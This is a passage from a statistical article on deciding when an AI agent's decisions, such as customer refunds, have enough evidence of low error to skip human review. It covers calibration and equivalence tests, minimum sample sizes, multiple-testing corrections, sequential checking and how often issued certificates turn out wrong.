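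Suppose an agent always gives a score of 0.92, which implies an 8% error rate, but is wrong 20% of the time. If staff check 60 cases, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level rejects perfect calibration when they find nine or more mistakes, and this agent passes 13% of the time. With 20 checks, the test rejects at five or more mistakes, and the agent passes 63% of the time. With one check it always passes, because even a well-calibrated agent would get that case wrong 8% of the time, which is above the 5% level. An operator who approves a slice whenever the test doesn't reject therefore has an incentive to check as few cases as possible.

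The refund slice passes such a test too, because its interval includes zero. But the interval also includes −0.09, which would mean an error rate of 17%.

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) makes this mistake with a calibration belt, a confidence band around a model's calibration curve. In the sample used to develop a mortality model, the belt contained the line of perfect calibration everywhere, and the paper takes this as a sign that the model is well calibrated. In an external sample, the model overestimated mortality when its predictions were above 0.42. The patients may have differed between the samples, so this doesn't prove that the first belt missed an error. But the first conclusion was weak anyway, because a wide enough belt contains the line even if the model is miscalibrated.

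*Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) reports a similar limitation. A test based on calibration bands detected the miscalibration of two overfitted models under only one split of the data, which used 60% for training and the rest for the bands.

### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing starts from the hypothesis that the gap is unacceptable, |Δ| ≥ ε, and the operator approves the slice only if the data reject that hypothesis. A thin slice has too little data to reject it, so the slice isn't approved. The same lack of data would have let it pass a test that starts from the hypothesis that the gap is acceptable.

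The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. One tries to reject Δ ≤ −ε and the other tries to reject Δ ≥ ε, each at level δ, and approval requires both to succeed. The true gap can't be beyond both limits at once, so the risk of a wrong approval is at most δ, not 2δ. Passing both tests at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% interval entirely within ±ε. The rule above uses a 95% interval, so it is stricter than it has to be, with a risk of about 2.5% for a slice whose gap is exactly at the limit. (This is not the share of approved slices that are bad, which the next section discusses.)

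The two kinds of test can disagree in either direction. All scores in this table are 0.92, and the intervals for the invented slices use the normal approximation.

| Slice | Observed gap | 95% interval | Perfect calibration | Verdict for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds, 60 weighted checks | +0.016 | −0.10 to +0.07 | Not rejected | Insufficient evidence |
| 200 checks | −0.05 | −0.097 to −0.003 | Rejected | Insufficient evidence |
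| 400 checks | −0.12 | −0.16 to −0.08 | Rejected | Failed |
| 5,000 checks | −0.02 | −0.028 to −0.012 | Rejected | Approved |

The last slice is certainly miscalibrated, but by an amount the operator has declared acceptable. The second is also miscalibrated, but the data don't show whether the gap is larger than 0.05.

Equivalence tests also exist for whole calibration curves. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) constructs confidence bands that are valid at any sample size, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of the event. The bands support inverted goodness-of-fit tests, in which a rejection means the model is good enough. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) describes a similar test for a wider class of outcomes, which an auditor can do by looking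 at a plot. Neither method will help much with 60 checks, because a band around a whole curve needs more data than a single average.

### How many checks an approval takes

For a slice with a constant score, the whole interval fits within the bound if its half-width is at most ε minus the size of the observed gap. Solving the two half-width formulas from the previous section for the sample size gives:

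Hoeffding: n_eff ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2(ε − |observed gap|)²)

Normal approximation: n_eff ≥ z² × p(1 − p) / (ε − |observed gap|)²

Here p is the accuracy. With ε = 0.05, 95% confidence and an observed gap of zero, these formulas give the sample sizes mentioned earlier, which are 738 for Hoeffding's inequality and about 114 for the normal approximation at an accuracy of 0.92.

The figure of 114 is a poor target for planning, because the observed gap won't be exactly zero even if the true gap is. With 114 checks, chance alone typically moves the estimate by 0.025, and the interval then extends past the bound. A perfectly calibrated slice would almost never be approved. To give it an 80% chance, the operator needs:

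n_eff ≥ (1.96 + 1.28)² × p(1 − p) / ε²

The 1.28 corresponds to a 10% chance of missing approval on each side. The result is about 310. The next table adds the equivalent figures for a one-sided bound.

| Basis | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, observed gap of zero | 600 | 738 |
| Normal approximation, observed gap of zero | 80 | 114 |
| Normal approximation, 80% chance of approval | 183 | 310 |

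The figures from the normal approximation are optimistic. If the auditor calculates the standard error at the 13% error rate that the data must rule out, the figure for the one-sided bound rises from 183 to about 245. A 90% interval would lower the figure for the two-sided bound from 310 to about 253.

All of these are effective sample sizes. The 60 refund checks have an effective size of about 43, so reaching 310 with the same mix of disputed and routine cases would take roughly 430 checks. Hoeffding's 738 is measured in Kish's n_eff, and reaching it would take about 1,220 checks. The company has only 140 such refunds on file.

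A slice that is better than its scores imply needs fewer checks under a one-sided bound. Galwaduge and Samarabandu give the one-sided Hoeffding requirement as ln(1/δ) divided by twice the squared distance between the error limit and the observed error rate. If the refund slice's error rate stayed at 6.4%, it would need 347 checks instead of 600. By contrast, a slice with a true gap of −0.03 is within the two-sided bound, but by the normal approximation, it would need about 1,900 checks for an 80% chance of approval.

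### The zero-error floor

The smallest sample that can support an approval is one with no mistakes. Let α be the highest acceptable error rate. If the true rate were α, the chance of n independent checks without a mistake would be (1 − α)^n. The operator can rule out α when this chance is at most δ, which gives:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − α)

To meet a limit of 5% at 95% confidence by this method, a slice needs at least 59 cases, however good the agent is.

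| Error limit | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17 | 22 | 34 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Tightening the error limit increases the required sample size far more than raising the confidence level does. At 95% confidence, the minimum sample size is roughly three divided by the error limit.

With a 5% limit, one mistake raises the number of checks required from 59 to 93, and two raise it to 124. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 checks without a mistake, so an operator who plans for exactly 59 will often refuse such an agent. Unequal weights or related cases raise the requirement further.

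Some published guarantees have a lower floor because they are weaker. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) screens orders for synthetic DNA and limits the expected share of hazardous orders that it misses. The method adds 1/(n + 1) to the observed miss rate, where n is the number of known hazards used for calibration. A limit of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 known hazards, about a third of the 2,995 in the table. With roughly 55 hazards available in each test, the method could not have certified a limit below about 1.8%.

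An expected rate averages over all the calibration samples that might have been drawn. A bound on that average can hold even if some samples produce thresholds that miss too many hazards, as long as other samples compensate. An operator has only one sample and must use the threshold it produces, so the declared bound uses the stronger guarantee.

### Minimum counts and interval widths

Many organisations use a simpler rule, such as a minimum of 30 cases. The best-documented example comes from the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of CDC, which publishes thousands of percentages from health surveys and needs an automatic way to suppress unreliable ones. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out its criteria:

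| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| n or n_eff below 30 | Suppress |
| 95% interval at least 30 points wide | Suppress |
| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide, and more than 130% of the estimate | Suppress |
| No events, or nothing but events | Send to a reviewer |
| Fewer than 8 degrees of freedom | Send to a reviewer |
| None of the above | Publish |

The interval is Clopper–Pearson, or Korn–Graubard for weighted surveys. The refund slice meets the minimum counts, with 60 checks and an n_eff of 43. Its interval for the error rate is about 17 points wide, which is 266% of the estimated 6.4%, so NCHS would suppress the error rate. The interval for accuracy is just as wide but only 18% of the estimated 93.6%, so NCHS would publish the accuracy. CDC's *Statistical reliability of estimates* explains that a double asterisk marks a published percentage whose complement is unreliable. An operator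 who saw only "93.6% accurate" on a dashboard would not know that the same data can't rule out an error rate of 16%.

The standard can also be stricter than the decision rule. If staff made 22 equally weighted checks and found no mistakes, NCHS would suppress the result because 22 is below its minimum of 30. But the one-sided upper limit on the error rate would be 12.7%, which meets the refund operator's 13% limit.

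These differences come from the standard's purpose. NCHS uses it to decide whether an estimate is stable enough to publish and sets no limit on the percentage itself, so an error rate of 40% can be published if the interval is narrow enough. Readers can also interpret a published number with care, and Parker and colleagues allow some reports to include an estimate that fails the criteria if subject experts can put it in context. When an agent acts alone, nobody interprets the estimate before the action.

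The thresholds are also conventions. For rates rather than proportions, NCHS's *Evaluation of the National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards* (2023) gives a minimum of 10 and a relative width of up to 160%. These may be sensible choices for publishing health statistics, but they are not based on the harm a wrong refund causes.

A minimum count alone can accept a slice with too little evidence, or treat the evidence as insufficient when the slice has clearly failed. A slice with two mistakes in 30 equally weighted checks meets a minimum of 30, but its true error rate could be nearly 20%. A slice with 15 mistakes in 25 checks misses that minimum, even though the lower end of its 95% interval is 39%, which is a clear failure. A limit on interval width has a similar problem, because a narrow interval can lie entirely outside the bound.

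The position of the interval should therefore decide the verdict. A minimum count is still useful as a condition for approval, because interval methods are least reliable when n_eff is small or there are few independent customers. It should only turn an approval into insufficient evidence, never the reverse. NCHS's practice of sending results with no events to a reviewer is also worth copying, since finding no events in a thin slice may mean that the checker was not looking carefully.

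### When more data would help

A refusal may mean that the operator has too few cases, or that the agent isn't good enough for more cases to help. Syed and Yasaei distinguish the two by comparing the observed error rate with the limit. If the observed rate is within the limit but its upper confidence bound is above it, more data might be enough. If the observed rate is above the limit, the agent appears to be the problem.

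They then used the system's existing predictions to project how many labelled alarms it would take for every run to certify some policy. The table shows results for their own splits of the data and for the dataset's official split, with candidate policy lists of two sizes. "Over 8,000" means the largest sample they tried was not enough.

| Limit on genuine alarms among those suppressed | Own divisions, 885 candidates | Own divisions, 59 | Official split, 885 | Official split, 59 |
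|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 8,000 | Never | Over 8,000 | Over 8,000 |
| 2% | Over 8,000 | Over 8,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 500 |
| 10% | 800 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The first setting had 1,555 alarms for calibration and the second had 1,661. With the official split, that was enough for a 5% limit, but a 2% limit would have required more. The one "never" marks a limit the model can't meet with those candidates, because its observed error rate was above 1% even at the smallest useful sample.

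The longer list needs more data because each extra candidate makes the required confidence level stricter, as with the automatic judge's 40 thresholds. In a separate check with a 5% limit, Syed and Yasaei chose a policy on one part of the data and tried to certify it on another. With the list of 885, they succeeded in only one of 15 runs. When they also used the first part to choose a shorter list, they succeeded in eight. They devised that method after seeing how badly the long list did, so they describe the finding as exploratory.

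An operator could produce a similar table from its own pilot data, but the numbers are only projections. They are also calculated as if alarms were independent, although the dataset averages more than two alarms per recording, so the true requirements may be higher.

The study also includes a thin slice that an overall certificate does not protect, the roughly 6% of alarms with no usable pulse signal. With a 5% limit, 7.5% of the suppressed alarms in this slice were genuine (16 of 213), compared with 2.9% of those with complete signals (180 of 6,133). These counts combine runs, so they include the same alarms several times. Syed and Yasaei argue that the slice is too small to certify separately, and that refusing to suppress its alarms would have little downside.

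Rare outcomes cause the same problem in legal cases. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, used 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to test a system that predicts whether the court found a violation. The system decides the clearest cases and leaves the others to a lawyer. Overall, it was correct in 96.8% of the cases it decided, above its 95% target, but only about 10% of all cases were ones where the court had found no violation.

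Saka split the cases randomly into calibration and test halves 200 times. The error rate on the test half exceeded the 5% limit in 1.5% of splits for violation cases and in 46% for no-violation cases. The method is supposed to exceed the limit in at most 5% of splits. Some of the no-violation failures may be due to chance, because the test halves also contained few no-violation cases.

The zero-error floor of 59 cases explains the difficulty. Saka reports about 75 no-violation cases per split, though 10% of 500 is 50. With 75 cases, a single mistake would prevent certification at 5%, and 50 cases would be too few even with no mistakes. The system also decided only 14% of cases alone. If that share were the same for no-violation cases, finding 59 that it decided alone for calibration would take about 4,200 labelled cases.

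The floor is easy to underestimate. For an earlier sample with about 25 no-violation cases in each split, Saka states that an error-free record would give an upper limit of 7%, but the exact one-sided limit at 95% confidence is 11%. More data could show either that the system meets the limit for this group or that it doesn't.

The refund operator is in a better position. If staff checked the other 80 routine refunds, every past case would have a weight of one. The slice would then meet the one-sided bound if they found at most six more mistakes, for a total of 11 in 140. If the true error rate were 8%, as the scores imply, a full check would find 11 or fewer mistakes only about 55% of the time.

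### The evidence that no method can avoid

A better statistical method could reduce these numbers somewhat, but only up to a limit. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies systems in which one AI component writes an answer and another scores it, with several attempts allowed. Experts grade a sample of the answers, and the organisation uses their grades to decide which answers to release without review. If no release rule passes the test, every task goes to a person.

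They prove a lower bound on the number of expert grades. It applies to any procedure that both keeps the error rate within α, except with probability δ, and reaches a target automation rate, except with probability η, whenever a good enough rule exists. The number of grades must be at least of the order of:

(ln(1/δ) + ln(1/η)) / m²

Here m is the margin between the limit α and the true error rate. Halving m roughly quadruples the requirement. The bound holds even if the procedure can run the AI an unlimited number of times and choose which answers the experts grade, because AI output alone may not reveal which answers an expert would reject.

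Their proof also gives a version with explicit constants. For a limit of 13%, a true error rate of 8%, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.20, it requires at least 152 grades. The normal approximation gave 183 or 245 for the same situation, so ordinary methods don't use many more grades than necessary. With a true error rate of 10.5%, the minimum rises to about 650. These figures are for the hardest cases, where the operator has no other information about the agent's error rate.

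When the margin is zero, no amount of data is enough. Cho and Sun note that if a rule's error rate is exactly α, their method approves it with probability at most δ, however many answers the experts grade. The same is true of a slice whose calibration gap is exactly ε, even though it meets the bound.

When there is a comfortable margin below the error limit, additional grades can greatly increase automation. Cho and Sun tested this on questions about financial reports, with a 5% error limit. As they added expert grades, the average share of questions released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The AI system did not change, so the low initial rate was due to a lack of evidence. Simple rules that released answers after consistently high scores either exceeded the error limit or automated at most 1.3% of questions.

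### Who sets ε and δ

Statistics can show whether a slice meets a limit, but the choice of limit depends on what mistakes cost. Cho and Sun leave it to the organisation. Saka gives a simple starting point, which is to automate a decision only if its chance of being wrong is at most:

cost of a review / cost of a wrong decision

Suppose a review costs $5 and a wrong refund decision costs $50. Automation then breaks even at a 10% error rate, so the refund operator's bound, which allows 13%, is too loose. A mean score of 0.92 implies an 8% error rate, so ε should be at most 0.02. With that smaller ε, the number of checks needed for an 80% chance of one-sided approval would rise from 183 to about 1,140, by the normal approximation.

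If a wrong decision cost only $25, the break-even rate would be 20% and ε could be 0.12. The 60 existing checks would then be enough to approve the slice, because the one-sided limit of 16.3% is below the break-even rate. ε should therefore depend on the cost of a wrong decision. A single value for all actions would set the evidence requirement too high for cheap mistakes and too low for expensive ones.

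The danger in this example is that an operator who has just seen the slice refused could decide that mistakes cost $25 after all. The limit should therefore be based on costs the operator wrote down before the audit, and someone other than the team responsible for the automation rate should approve any change. NCHS requires its staff to justify departures from its standard, and the same requirement would be a reasonable minimum here. The cost of a mistake should also include the cost to the customer, which the company's accounts may leave out.

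Saka suggests that a company could write a certified limit into its deployment policy and show it to a regulator or insurer. This would make quiet changes harder, but outsiders would need to know exactly what the limit covers. In the alarm study, raising the limit from 5% to 10% allowed all 15 runs to certify a policy. It also increased the number of genuine alarms suppressed from 105 to 690 out of 4,323, far more than the doubling that someone who read only the two limits would have expected. The increase was this large because the system suppressed many more alarms and a larger share of them were genuine.

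Relaxing δ usually helps less than relaxing ε. For the refund slice, accepting a 10% rather than a 5% risk of wrongly approving a slice at the limit would lower the one-sided requirement from 183 to 133. Syed and Yasaei tried the same change in 24 combinations of settings and gained one or two certified runs in five of them. For actions that are hard to reverse, there is a good argument for a smaller δ as well as a smaller ε, because a wrong approval may cause damage before anyone notices. A δ of 1% would raise the refund slice's requirement from 183 to about 296.

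## Many slices, repeated checks and rare approvals

The 5% risk of a wrong approval applies to one slice and one look at the data. An operator with many slices takes that risk again for each of them. Suppose the company divides its refunds into 100 slices by language, customer type and amount, and the agent's error rate is just above 13% in every one. Each slice has about a 5% chance of passing, so the operator will approve about five of them, all wrongly. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is:

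1 − (1 − 0.05)^100 = 99.4%

Even with ten slices, it is 40%. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) gives the same figure for ten tests of one forecaster, and a slightly lower one when the tests share data. The danger comes mostly from slices close to the limit, since a slice with a 25% error rate would almost never pass a full check of 140 cases.

### Dividing the risk between slices

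The *Bonferroni correction* tests each of the K slices at the stricter level δ/K, so the separate risks add up to at most δ, even if the slices share data. The stricter level means that every slice needs more evidence. The table uses the refund operator's 13% error limit, and its last two columns are for the case where staff check all 140 refunds in the less common language.

| Slices | Confidence for each | Fewest checks, with no mistakes | Checks for an 80% chance of approval | Mistakes allowed in 140 | Chance of approval if the error rate is 8% |
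|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 22 | 183 | 11 | 55% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 39 | 344 | 8 | 20% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 55 | 503 | 6 | 6% |

The required number of checks grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of K, but this doesn't help a slice with only 140 cases. With 100 slices, the refund slice would almost always be refused even if its scores were perfectly calibrated.

The operator can divide δ unequally if it decides the shares in advance. Suppose nine of the ten slices have thousands of checks each and would pass at almost any confidence level. Giving each of them 0.1% leaves 4.1% for the refund slice, which could then pass with up to 11 mistakes in 140 checks, as many as if it were the only slice. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) also describes a method that transfers an approved slice's share to the slices still waiting. If ten slices start with equal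 shares and nine pass, the last one gets the full 5%.

### Testing in a fixed order

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing δ. The operator ranks the slices in advance and tests them in order, each at the full δ, until one fails. The operator then refuses that slice and all later ones. The risk of any wrong approval is still at most δ, because a wrong approval can occur only if the earliest unacceptable slice in the order passes its test, and the risk of that is at most δ.

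No slice needs extra labels for its own test, but a slice late in the order may never be tested. Suppose ten well-calibrated slices have 183 checks each, which gives each one an 80% chance of passing. The tenth is approved only if all ten pass, and the probability of that is 11%. On average, the operator would approve 3.6 slices this way and 4.7 with Bonferroni. A thin slice is unlikely to be approved if it is tested last, but testing it first may block all the others.

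The method works much better for choosing between thresholds within one slice. Neighbouring thresholds release mostly the same cases, so they tend to pass or fail together. Angelopoulos and colleagues found large improvements over Bonferroni in such problems.

An operator with several slices and several thresholds can combine the two methods. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for a system in which a small language model decides which documents match a query and leaves uncertain ones to an expensive model. It fixes all candidate thresholds before obtaining labels, arranges them into tracks, and divides δ between the tracks. It then tests each track from its most cautious threshold to its most lenient. If no threshold passes, the expensive model handles every document. With one track per slice, the refund operator could test ten slices at 0.5% each, however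 many thresholds it tries within each.

### Limiting the share of wrong approvals

Both methods limit the chance of even one wrong approval. *Posterior consistency of Dirichlet mixtures of beta densities* (2008) calls this standard too strict even for a moderate number of tests, because it blocks many real discoveries. An alternative is to limit the *false discovery rate*, here the expected share of approvals that are wrong.

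The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, starts with a *p-value* for each slice. In this case, that is the chance of finding so few mistakes if the true error rate were 13%. The operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most:

k × δ / K

It then approves the first k slices. If 50 of 100 slices pass, the cutoff is 0.025, compared with 0.0005 under Bonferroni. The refund slice could then be approved with ten mistakes in 140 checks instead of six, and a slice with no mistakes would need at least 27 checks instead of 55.

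The guarantee is weaker, however, because with 50 approvals and a false discovery rate of 5%, two or three may be wrong. Every slice also counts equally toward the rate, so controlling it doesn't limit the number of customers affected. Each approval loosens the cutoff for the remaining slices, which helps a thin slice when others do well, even though good results in Spanish are no evidence that the agent handles Finnish refunds correctly. The usual guarantee also requires the slices to be independent or positively related in a particular way. *On the false discovery rate and an asymptotically optimal rejection curve* (2009) gives the exact rate in the standard independent case as δ times the share of unacceptable slices.

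False discovery rate control makes sense for choosing which slices to audit more closely. For deciding which slices can go without human review, limiting the chance of any wrong approval seems the better default, because blocking a good slice only means that people keep reviewing its cases.

### Slices drawn after the results

All these corrections require the operator to know how many slices it tried. If someone draws the slice boundaries after seeing the results, the true count includes every slice they would have accepted.

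Suppose staff have checked 100 refunds, and the agent's true error rate is just over 13% for refunds of every size. An analyst sorts the refunds by amount and looks for a cutoff, such as $180, below which the slice passes at 95% confidence. A cutoff chosen in advance would have at most a 5% chance of passing. By an exact binomial calculation, the chance that at least one cutoff passes is about 14%. Trying cutoffs from the other end, or sorting by date or customer age, raises that chance further. "Refunds under $180" sounds like a cautious scope for an agent, and the final report would not show that luck determined the cutoff.

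Splitting a slice can also hide a failure. With 15 mistakes in 60 checks, the 95% interval for the error rate starts at 14.7%, so the slice fails. If someone divides it into four slices of 15 checks, each with about four mistakes, the intervals start at about 8% and the verdict becomes insufficient evidence. Feng and colleagues warn of a similar problem in tests that divide cases into bins to find miscalibrated groups, because the bins may split such a group and make it harder to detect.

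Operators can use their data to choose slice boundaries, but they need separate checks to test the resulting slices. Feng and colleagues use one part of the data to train models that predict where the scores are wrong, and the rest to test whether those predictions hold. If operators use the 60 existing refund checks to set a boundary at $180, those checks can't also count as evidence for approving refunds below it. Staff would have to check new refunds, which is a lot of work for a thin slice, so it helps to define slices from known differences, such as language or refund policy, before checking any refunds.

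### Checking after every new label

The refund operator might ask staff to check refunds one at a time and approve the slice as soon as the upper limit falls below 13%. This creates the same problem as moving the cutoff. If the true error rate is 13%, the operator has about a 14% chance of approving the slice within the first 100 checks. If checking continues indefinitely, approval is certain, because chance will eventually produce a good enough run.

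An ordinary 95% interval has 95% coverage only at one sample size chosen in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference by the position of "for all t", which is inside the probability statement for a confidence sequence. The operator can therefore check the interval after every label and stop at any time.

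Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula. Adapted to t independent, equally weighted outcomes between 0 and 1, it is:

mean ± 0.85 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / t)

The term ln ln(2t) accounts for the repeated looks and grows extremely slowly. After 60 checks the margin is 25.5 percentage points, compared with 17.5 for a single Hoeffding interval. Reaching a margin of 5 points takes about 1,720 checks instead of 738. Howard and colleagues also give versions that the operator can tune to be narrowest near a planned sample size, and one of these would need only about 920 checks. They report that their tightest general version stays less than twice as wide as a single-look interval from the normal approximation.

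Like Hoeffding's inequality, these formulas require more data than necessary when an agent is usually right. An operator who only needs to decide whether to approve a slice can use a running score, which statisticians call an *e-value*. The score starts at 1. Each correct decision multiplies it by 0.92/0.87, and each mistake by 0.08/0.13. Each factor is the probability of that result at an 8% error rate divided by its probability at a 13% error rate. The operator approves the slice if the score reaches 1/δ, or 20. If the true error rate is 13% or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks it. Valentin uses the same construction for the opposite purpose, to raise an alarm when a forecaster is overconfident.

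With no mistakes, a slice needs 54 checks for approval under this method, compared with 22 for a single planned look. Each mistake adds about nine checks. If the true error rate is 8%, approval takes roughly 240 checks on average. The method needs care when results arrive late. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that simply multiplying the factors is not generally valid when forecasts look several periods ahead, and that one repair makes the test much less able to detect miscalibration. An operator who relies on disputes that customers file weeks later could face a similar problem.

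A small operator may not need to look at the results continuously. It could plan three looks, after 60, 100 and 140 checks, and give each a third of δ. At the last look, the refund slice could then have at most nine mistakes instead of 11.

### When approvals are rare

The corrections limit the risk that the whole process ends in a wrong approval, but the person who acts on an approval wants to know how likely that approval is to be wrong. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) shows that the two probabilities can be very different when data is scarce.

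Balaji used seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems, and trained five kinds of score to predict which answers were correct. Some scores used the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and one, a *probe*, used its internal state. Each model had between 67 and 158 problems for calibration, about as many as an expert might grade by hand. The standard certificate works as follows:

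1. Choose up to 20 set sizes in advance, such as the top 20 answers by score, the top 30 and so on.
2. For each set, count the wrong answers and calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate, with the failure probability δ = 10% divided by the number of sizes.
3. Use the largest set with an upper limit within the permitted error rate α, and release future answers that score above its threshold.
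4. If no set qualifies, withhold the certificate and release nothing.

Dividing δ by 20 raises the minimum number of answers needed for a certificate, even when all of them are correct. For α = 10%, that minimum is 51 answers above the threshold. When Balaji set α at three-quarters of each model's overall error rate, the procedure issued a certificate in at most 10% of calibration samples for 15 of the 21 main model-score combinations.

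The central result follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let P be the probability that the procedure issues a certificate. A withheld certificate can't be wrong, because nothing is released, so every failure involves an issued one. The procedure fails with probability at most δ, and therefore:

P(wrong | issued) = P(wrong and issued) / P(issued) ≤ δ / P

With δ = 10% and P = 20%, up to half of the issued certificates can be wrong. If P is 10% or less, all of them can be wrong. Balaji proves this with a procedure that does not use the data, releases everything with probability P and otherwise releases nothing. If the model's error rate is above the limit, every certificate from this procedure is wrong, but the procedure fails with probability at most δ.

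The false discovery rate has the same weakness, because it counts as zero when the operator approves nothing. *False discovery and false nondiscovery rates in single-step multiple testing procedures* describes the statistician John Storey's alternative, which divides the rate by the probability of at least one approval. According to *Error-rate and decision-theoretic methods of multiple testing*, Storey preferred this version because that probability makes the ordinary rate harder to interpret.

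At a fixed threshold, a slice's error rate is either acceptable or not, so the share of wrong approvals only makes sense across many slices. Suppose 50 good slices have an error rate of 8% and 50 bad ones have a rate just over 13%. With 22 checks per slice and no correction, the operator would approve about eight good slices and 2.3 bad ones, so 23% of its approvals would be wrong. With 140 checks per slice, it would approve about 28 good slices and two bad ones, and 7% would be wrong. The chance of approving each bad slice is close to 5% in both cases, but good slices pass less often when there are fewer checks.

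### How often issued certificates were wrong

Real test sets were too small to show whether a certificate was wrong, so Balaji simulated scores with known error rates and drew 20,000 calibration samples for each of eight settings. These are four of them:

| Error rate of all answers | Permitted error rate | Certificates issued | Wrong, among all samples | Wrong, among issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
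| 16% | 12% | 56% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 9% | 7% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 16% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 52% |
| 22% | 11% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 69% |

The procedure failed in at most 0.3% of all samples, far below the permitted 10%, but up to 69% of the certificates it issued were wrong. In a more extreme setting, it issued only two certificates in 20,000 samples, and both were wrong.

In most of the wrong certificates, the true error rate exceeded the limit only slightly. In the seven settings with enough failures to judge, the median true error rate was 4% to 12% above the limit in relative terms, so a limit of 8% might mean an actual rate of about 9%. The two certificates in the extreme setting missed by 54% and 63%. An operator might accept the typical overshoot, but it would still be a mistake to read "90% confidence" as a 90% chance that a particular certificate is right.

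### Issuing certificates more often

Balaji's alternative uses fixed-sequence testing to avoid dividing δ by 20. It sets the thresholds using training data, so they don't depend on the calibration results. It also uses a simulation based on the training data to choose a starting threshold that should leave enough answers to pass even with a few mistakes. It then tests more lenient thresholds at the full δ until one doesn't pass, and uses the last one that did. Starting at the strictest threshold would usually end the sequence immediately, because too few answers score above it for the test to pass.

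With α again at three-quarters of the overall error rate, the new method issued certificates in 28% of calibration samples on average, compared with 10% for the standard method. The average automation rate, counting withheld certificates as zero, rose from 5% to 16%, with improvements for all 21 combinations of model and score. Reducing the number of set sizes in the standard method from 20 to five raised its average automation rate to only 7%.

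In simulations, the new method failed in at most 5.5% of samples. Where it issued certificates at least 40% of the time, 6% to 11% of those certificates were wrong, and the share was higher where it issued fewer. So the method doesn't directly limit the error rate among issued certificates, but it lowers the ceiling on that rate, δ/P, by raising P.

Balaji also tried a version that starts at whichever set size passes first. With α equal to the overall error rate, this version automated 43% of answers, compared with 21% for the standard method. But it has no proof of validity because it uses the calibration results to choose where to start, which is the same mistake as drawing a slice around the good results.

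The study covers small models and one set of mathematics problems, so the rates may be quite different for an agent that handles refunds. The δ/P result doesn't depend on the models or the problems.

### Estimating the approval rate before labelling

An operator should therefore report how many slices it assessed as well as how many it approved. Ten approvals at 95% confidence are reassuring if the operator tested 12 slices. If it tested 200 without correcting for multiple tests, it would expect to approve ten even if every slice were just outside the bound.

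It should also estimate P before paying for labels. The simulation that sets Balaji's starting point also predicts how often the method will issue a certificate. Its predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points, when the average certificate rate was 28%, but they ranked the 21 combinations fairly well (correlation 0.70). That is accurate enough to identify audits that are unlikely to produce an approval.

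A binomial calculation is enough to find the refund slice's chance of approval. With a full check, the chance is 55% at an error rate of 8%, as given earlier, and falls to 19% if the true rate is 10.5%, which is still acceptable. With only 22 checks, the chance is 16% even at an error rate of 8%, compared with nearly 5% for a slice whose error rate is just outside the bound. An operator with capacity for 2,200 checks would learn little by spreading them over 100 slices like this one. It could instead give about 180 checks each to the 12 slices where automation would save the most work.

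## Borrowing evidence from other slices and collecting more

Even a full check of the refund slice may not provide enough evidence for approval. The operator could add evidence from similar slices or cheaper labels, or check more cases. Borrowed evidence always depends on an assumption that a thin slice rarely has enough data to test.

### Merging two slices

The simplest remedy is to merge the slice with a similar one. Suppose staff have checked 600 refunds in a related language and found 15 mistakes in 60 randomly chosen refunds in the less common language.

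| Slice | Checks | Mistakes | Error rate | One-sided upper limit | Verdict for a 13% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related language | 600 | 42 | 7.0% | 9.0% | Approved |
| Less common language | 60 | 15 | 25.0% | 36% | Failed |
| Merged | 660 | 57 | 8.6% | 10.7% | Approved |

The merged slice passes comfortably, even though one in four decisions in the less common language is wrong. The merged error rate is weighted by the number of cases, and only 9% of the cases are in that language. If the related language's error rate stays at 7%, the less common language's could rise to 73% without pushing the merged rate above 13%.

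Merging therefore assumes that both slices have about the same error rate. Before seeing any results, the operator needs a reason to believe this, such as identical refund rules and forms. A test that finds no difference between the slices isn't a good enough reason. The actual refund slice has a weighted error rate of 6.4%, 0.6 points below the related language, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −8 to +7 points. The true error rate in the less common language could be 14% even though the test finds no difference.

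### Partial pooling

Merging gives both slices the same estimate. *SureMap* (2024), a method for evaluating models by subgroup, starts from this fully pooled estimate and its opposite, a separate average for each group, which is unbiased but can be far off when a group has few samples. *Partial pooling* takes a weighted average of a slice's own (*direct*) estimate and a prediction based on the other slices:

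pooled estimate = γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction

γ = σ² / (σ² + ψ)

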